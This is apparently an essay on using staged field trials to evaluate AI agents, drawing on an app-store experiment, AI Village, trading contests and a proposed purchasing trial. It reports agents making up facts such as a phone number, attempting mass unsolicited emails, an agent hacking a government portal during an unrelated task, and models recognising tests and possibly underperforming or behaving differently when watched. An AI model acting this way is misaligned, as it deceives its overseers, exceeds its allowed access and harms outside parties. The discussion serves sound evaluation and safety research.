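Agents have done better at tasks with a clear end. In the first experiment of the CRUX series, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, software that lets a model control a computer for days. Benchmarks had shown that such models could write code, but few had tested whether an agent could obtain certificates, publish a privacy policy and complete a company's forms.

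The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times:

- Four interventions had nothing to do with the agent's ability. Apple's rules required some of them, such as approving a login, and one followed a crash in OpenClaw.
- The fifth was avoidable. The agent could not find login details that it had already received. After a hint, it searched again and found a stored key that let it carry on.

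The run cost about $1,000, but development and submission accounted for only $25. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of the usual 30, so the total reflects their settings more than the price of making an app. Partway through, without being told to, the agent handed the checks to cheaper helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

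Although the agent succeeded, the records also show that it made up a telephone number for Apple's form. It could have asked for help, as it had earlier when it lacked a password. The researchers had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. A contest that penalises interventions could have the same effect.

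Apple's approval was a weak check on quality. The app's sound switch did nothing, and its picture in the store had obvious formatting errors. Apple raised no objections, so the trial didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because a spammer could set up such an agent once and then use it to submit many apps.

### Months in the AI Village

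AI Village, a project of the non-profit AI Digest, has run for much longer. Several agents work together towards open-ended goals, with little human help after the initial set-up. In their survey, Kapoor and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 a year. The agents have built word games and started a newsletter, and the models of late 2025 did noticeably better than earlier ones. But the agents also invented facts, got stuck in loops, had trouble with buttons and menus, and once tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

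One member of the survey team works for AI Digest, so the survey is partly the project's own account. The village is useful for noticing odd behaviour because agents face many situations over several months, but it is poorly suited to comparing models because the goals change and the agents affect one another's work.

### Trading and forecasting

A trading contest gives every model a clear score, but luck strongly affects that score. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency futures with $10,000 of real money for about two and a half weeks. All six had the same price data and instructions, and they traded without human help. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%, and DeepSeek's model made a small profit. The other four lost money, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost more than half of their $10,000.

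If each of six traders had an even chance of making a profit, and their results were independent, at least two would finish ahead 89% of the time. So two profitable models are no evidence of skill. Investors often measure skill by the Sharpe ratio, S, which is a trader's average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the yearly returns. After T years, a trader's record should stand out from luck by about

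z ≈ S√T

standard errors. Statisticians usually look for a z of about 2. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good, would reach only 0.22 in two and a half weeks and would need four years to reach 2. The heavy losses are more informative than the ranking, because they show that some models took enormous risks, whether or not they were unlucky.

Forecasting contests provide more evidence about each entrant, and entrants cannot have memorised the answers because the events have not happened yet. In the Metaculus Cup of summer 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth, ahead of most of the human entrants. The contest had 60 questions, so a forecaster who favours the correct outcome 80% of the time would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and more if several questions depended on the same events. Eighth place is therefore good evidence that the system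 could compete with keen amateurs, but weak evidence of its exact rank in skill.

### One application, three kinds of test

In the trials in Anthropic's office, the employees who bought snacks from the agent also tried to trick it. The shop's profits therefore reflect both the agent's skill at business and its resistance to attack.

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which began in 2024, tests the same application through red teaming, model testing and field testing. In model testing, evaluators check whether the application can do what its developers say it can. In field testing, people use it as they normally would. The pilot's three tasks were discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals and helping people find their way around. NIST ran the pilot mainly to try out the test environment, so it is better evidence about the method than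 about the applications.

Comparing results across levels helps show why an application fails. If it passes the model tests but fails with ordinary users, the tests have missed something that happens in normal use. If it fails only under red teaming, its developers know to work on security. The newsroom trial could not separate these explanations because almost every customer was also an attacker.

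### Which failures were new?

Some of the failures in these trials had already appeared in cheaper tests, and later versions of the shop avoided others.

| Failure | Had earlier tests shown it? | Have newer models overcome it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not finding enough customers | No, because the simulation provides them | No |
| Sending spam and false invoices | Largely missed, because business simulations involve no real strangers | No, it happened in September 2026 |
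| Giving goods away to persuasive customers | Red teaming had shown that people could manipulate models, but the shop simulation had not | Sonnet 4.5 had not |
| Inventing facts, such as an account or a phone number | Yes | Not by Opus 4.6 |
| Forgetting earlier orders and policies | Yes, Vending-Bench was designed to test long runs | No, it continued in the café and the gift shop |
| Selling below cost | Not clearly | Mostly, by the second phase of the office shop |
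| Trouble with buttons and menus | Yes | Partly, since the CRUX agent could click through dialogs |

Most of the failures that benchmarks missed involve other people. Designers can add a dishonest supplier to a simulation once they have met one, but they did not think of forged board minutes until a journalist did. A closed test also has no strangers who could receive a false invoice.

The last column is less certain than the second, because researchers rarely repeated a trial with only the model changed. Anthropic improved the tools along with the model, so better tools may explain why the shop stopped selling at a loss. The newsroom's forgery fooled a model from 2025, and a model from late 2026 might recognize it as fake. Anthropic could easily test this by showing the same documents to its current models.

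## Could staged field trials serve in the evaluation of frontier AI?

Most field trials of AI agents so far have been one-off demonstrations. Three papers argue for more regular trials, each for a different purpose.

Sculley and colleagues value competitions mainly because the tasks are new, and they think a generative model should be tested on problems unlike any it has encountered before. In some contests, the answers do not exist when teams submit their entries. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before any laboratory had determined those functions, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize froze each entrant's model for three months, then tested it on software faults that people had reported during that time.

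Kapoor and colleagues want a small number of long, messy trials, with experts reading the records closely. The trials are meant to warn institutions early enough to prepare, because if an agent can do something once under favourable conditions, many agents may soon do it routinely.

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argue that governments should track AI as they track inflation. They suggest that governments host competitions as pilot projects, for instance to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems or to measure the progress of industrial robots. They admit that experts could learn similar things by reading research papers, at much lower cost. Reading papers works less well for robots, because laboratories test them in such different conditions.

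### Where the proposals conflict

| | Sculley and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues | Whittlestone and Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Fair comparison on new tasks | Early warning | Tracking progress for policy |
| Should it rank models? | Yes | No, a few runs cannot do this cleanly | Yes, to make companies compete on traits such as fairness |
| Can others repeat it? | They can repeat the procedure but not the test | Hardly, but they can check the published records | They need to, because a trend requires comparable measurements |

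Kapoor and colleagues are right about ranking agents in long trials. An agent that spends ten days on one job produces one result, and it can take hundreds of results to tell two good agents apart. Sculley and colleagues draw instead on data science contests, where each entry is tested on many cases.

The conflict over reproducibility is harder to resolve. A government that reuses its tasks every year will soon be measuring how much the tasks have leaked, but if it replaces them, it cannot tell whether the models improved or the tasks got easier. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) proposed sequences of challenges that build on one another, but these have the same problem.

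One way to compare results across years is to keep an entrant the same instead of the tasks. The organisers could store an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and run it on each year's new tasks. If its score falls from 40% to 30%, the tasks have become harder, and the organisers can allow for that when comparing other entrants' scores with the previous year's. They would have to replace the stored model once it solved nearly all or nearly none of the tasks.

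Kaggle's best protection against leaks is to run entrants' programs on its own computers with no network connection. This protection is also unavailable for most frontier models, because developers of the leading closed models do not hand over their files and an agent that has to use websites cannot work offline. Sculley and colleagues' rule about leaks therefore limits organisers to using each task once.

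### Few runs at a high price

A report of one success may leave out many failures. An agent with a 5% chance of completing a job has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend publishing success rates and costs alongside the best result where possible. One success in 20 is still important for early warning, but the 19 failures matter more to someone deciding whether to let an agent use a bank account unsupervised.

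Repeating a trial multiplies its cost. The trials that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. Repeating that 299 times would cost almost $6 million. Other jobs, such as publishing the iPhone app, are much cheaper.

Outsiders' patience is also limited. Kapoor and colleagues stopped their two dry runs before submitting an app, to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. Sending Apple 299 test apps would be the kind of spam they warned about. Repeated runs therefore need a closed setting, where paid participants play the customers and officials, with only a few runs on live services. This is less realistic, but paid participants can still argue, misunderstand and lie in ways that a simulation's designers did not foresee.

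### Models that can tell they are being tested

A model that recognises a test might behave differently in it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about every record. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test:

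P(eval) = (1/K) Σ vₖ

Here K is the number of questions, and vₖ is 1 if the answer to question k points to a test and 0 otherwise. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

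These figures show what models can do when asked, not whether they do it unprompted. The scores are also biased by which model wrote the replies. In one experiment, this accounted for 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations, because every judge rated Claude's conversations as more natural. Li and colleagues corrected for part of this bias.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models' written reasoning showed signs that they were treating a task as a test. In 11 of 15 models, the rate stayed below 5% in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found such signs to be very rare, but warns that models are probably sometimes aware of being tested without writing it down. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language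 Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models do say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do.

At least one evaluator has nevertheless found the problem serious enough to withhold a verdict. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Scheming research*, the company's list of its tests for deception and sabotage. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case of this kind, in which the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

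How much it matters that a model knows it is being tested depends on what the trial is meant to find out. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was in an evaluation, partly because they doubted they could hide it. They argue that an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. That is right about successes, but a failure is less conclusive because a model might underperform on purpose. Conduct is the hardest to interpret, since a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions will have no real consequences.

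Realistic surroundings should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but a closed trial with actors may have clues of its own. Organisers can check for these by running the trial's records through the test that Li and colleagues built. Access to a model's internals would help more. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. Apollo Research argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that evaluators now need such access to test for deception. For a closed model, only the developer can grant it.

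### Harm to people outside the trial

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent with the harmless task of researching medical spending hacked into an Australian government statistics portal on 19 June 2026. The portal covers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from one health agency, and it retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. It was an internal agent without the safeguards that public models usually have.

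OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, calling the direct effects "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable".

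The breach happened during a task that had nothing to do with hacking, so organisers cannot assume that an ordinary task is safe. They could have blocked it by letting agents visit only approved addresses. Kapoor and colleagues recommend a second program that watches the agent in real time, because people who read the records afterwards are too late to intervene. Organisers should also have a named contact at every outside service involved and promise to report any incident within a day.

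These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how the attack on Hugging Face, a month after the Medicare breach, began inside a closed hacking test. Trials that invite an agent to break into computer systems need much stronger isolation than trials of office work, and some should not take place at all.

Other abilities are too dangerous to demonstrate in public. If organisers showed that a model can help to make a weapon, people would also learn which model to use. Organisers can sometimes use a harmless substitute, as DARPA did when it planted flaws in copies of real programs. In biology, a harmless laboratory task can stand in for some steps, but it cannot establish whether the model could help with the dangerous ones, and testing those realistically would create the same hazard.

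### Developers who stay away, and trials staged for show

A competition provides no evidence about a model whose developer does not enter. For released models this is a minor problem, because an evaluator can buy access like anyone else. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to work this way, without privileged access to companies' internal information. But a developer's terms of service may forbid the probing that a safety test requires. Kapoor and colleagues ask developers to promise outside evaluators legal protection for such work.

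If a government tests only the models customers can buy, it learns of a danger no earlier than the public does. Testing an unreleased model requires either the developer's consent or a law. Australia intends to use the law, and according to *Australia plots AI crackdown*, a new regulator will be able to impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not allow independent checks of their models.

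Publicity can also distort a trial by rewarding whatever looks impressive and encouraging companies to enter specially tuned versions of their models. Organisers can instead run a trial without an audience, prizes or rankings, hide the models' names from the judges and publish every attempt. But they would then have to pay for work that a famous contest gets almost free.

### Which questions suit a trial

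| Question | Does a staged trial suit it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How often does an agent fail at an ordinary job? | Yes | Organisers can repeat the job hundreds of times |
| Can it work for days without help? | Yes | Full disks and forgotten orders take time to cause trouble |
| Can people talk it into breaking its rules? | Yes | Human testers can adapt to what the agent does |
| Can it work with people and other agents? | Yes, but at a higher price | A whole team counts as only one run |
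| Will it cause a catastrophe in very rare circumstances? | No | The trial would need too many runs, and the circumstances may never arise in it |
| Could it help someone to make a biological weapon? | Mostly no | A realistic test would be dangerous |

Testing for rare failures quickly becomes unaffordable. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, organisers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. At $1,000 per run, that would cost about $30 million. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would cost about $3 billion. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the trial.

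A trial can still look for warning signs, such as an agent that gets around a restriction to finish its work. Finding one is informative, but a trial that finds none gives little evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic makes the related point that a worrying result in its own staged tests should change people's view of the risk only to the extent that a similar situation could arise in real use and the model would behave the same way there.

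### A trial, step by step

Suppose that a government wants to know whether companies can safely leave an agent in charge of purchasing. A trial could run as follows:

1. The organisers write down the claim under test: "The agent makes an unauthorised payment on fewer than 1% of working days." They define "unauthorised" before the first run. Anthropic's C compiler shows why this matters. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a program well below professional standard, and both could point to the same result.
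2. People with purchasing experience invent several hundred working days, each with its own orders, suppliers and problems. The organisers draw 299 at random. Developers learn what types of problem to expect but nothing more. All the models in the trial face the same days in the same week, and the organisers never use those days again.
3. The organisers hold unscored rehearsals. Kapoor and colleagues found several faults in their own set-up this way. At least one rehearsal should be as long and as busy as the trial itself, because the AI Cyber Challenge's smaller rehearsals did not prevent breakdowns in the final.
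4. Each run has the same time limit and a budget of $1,000. The developer chooses the prompts and tools, and then nobody may change them.
5. Staff log every intervention, with the time and the reason. The judges decide whether the agent or the equipment was at fault, since this can be a matter of opinion. The organisers publish the results both with and without the runs in which someone helped.
6. The organisers record everything on machines that the agent cannot reach, and a monitoring program can stop a run. Afterwards, people and software search the records for mistakes and cheating. The record of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers will miss things that outsiders may find later.
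7. Judges with no ties to the developers check the payments without knowing which model made them. Experienced human buyers work through 50 of the same days, to show how often people make such mistakes.
8. In 60 further runs, paid testers try to trick the agent, for example with forged invoices. The organisers score these runs separately from the other 299, much as NIST's ARIA programme separates red teaming from field testing.
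9. The organisers repeat the 299 days in a laboratory simulation, where software plays the suppliers. If it reveals the same failures at similar rates, the next evaluation can use the cheaper test.
10. The organisers publish the results promptly, including abandoned runs. They hold back details that could help an attacker until the affected companies have had time to respond. A date fixed in advance prevents a short delay from becoming a permanent one.

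The laboratory comparison might be the most useful step. Many field trials have revealed surprising failures, but few have included a test of the same agent on the same tasks in simulation, so it is hard to tell how many of these failures a simulation would have missed.

### What it would cost

The 299 runs would cost about $299,000 per model. The other amounts in the table are rough assumptions, not quotations.

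| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scored runs | 299 at $1,000 | $299,000 |
| Rehearsals | 20 at $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Runs with dishonest testers | 60 at $1,000 | $60,000 |
| People playing suppliers and colleagues | 95 days at $400, with four runs per person at a time | $38,000 |
| Judges | Two hours for each of 359 runs, at $100 an hour | $71,800 |
| Human buyers | 50 days at $400 | $20,000 |
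| Laboratory simulation | 299 runs at $100 | $29,900 |
| Total | | $538,700 |

The organisers' salaries and the writing of the tasks would add to the trial's cost, but the total would probably still be less than the $1.5 million that DARPA paid for third place in the AI Cyber Challenge.

Organisers could save money on bad agents by starting with 60 runs, which cost $60,000, and paying for the rest only if the agent makes no unauthorised payments. An agent that makes one on 5% of days has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in those 60 runs.

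A good agent is more expensive to test, and it may still fail the trial by chance. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, the claim is correct, but the agent has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A longer trial of 473 runs that allows one failure would raise this to 92%, for an extra $174,000. The organisers have to choose between the two plans beforehand, because extending the trial only after seeing a failure would give the agent a second chance that the calculation does not account for.

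### Who could run it, and when

Government institutes are the most obvious organisers. Whittlestone and Clark argue that a government should set the aims and keep the data itself, but can hire universities or companies to do the rest. Otherwise, they fear, industry will assess its own systems. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute carry out independent assessments, but the institute may struggle to find staff. After the announcement, the head of the Australian Computer Society, a professional body, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?"

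The alternatives have weaknesses too. University groups such as Kapoor's are independent but have small budgets. Evaluation companies often sell to developers. Kaggle knows more than most about preventing leaks, but it belongs to Google, which would be one of the main entrants.

Some governments already get access to models before release, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested unreleased models. That access could make a trial much more useful, if there is enough time. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research received a first version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Twelve days would barely have covered Apple's review of the iPhone app and would have been too short for a month-long shop. But 60 one-day runs can take place in parallel and finish within a week, if the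 tasks, staff and rehearsals are ready before the model arrives.

The trial could have two stages. Before release, the government would pay for the first 60 runs and share the results privately with the developer. If the agent made an unauthorised payment during these runs, the developer would have reason to limit unattended use until it understood the fault, although the payment would not prove the agent unsafe. After release, the organisers would run the full trial on the version that customers can buy, which may differ from the version tested before release.

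The government should also decide in advance what it will do with each result. Whittlestone and Clark warn that a measurement body can easily produce information that never reaches the people who make decisions. The government could, for example, bar public agencies from letting an agent make payments unattended until it has passed. "No verdict" should be among the permitted results, as it was for Apollo, because a model that recognised the trial and behaved perfectly would not have shown how it behaves with real money.
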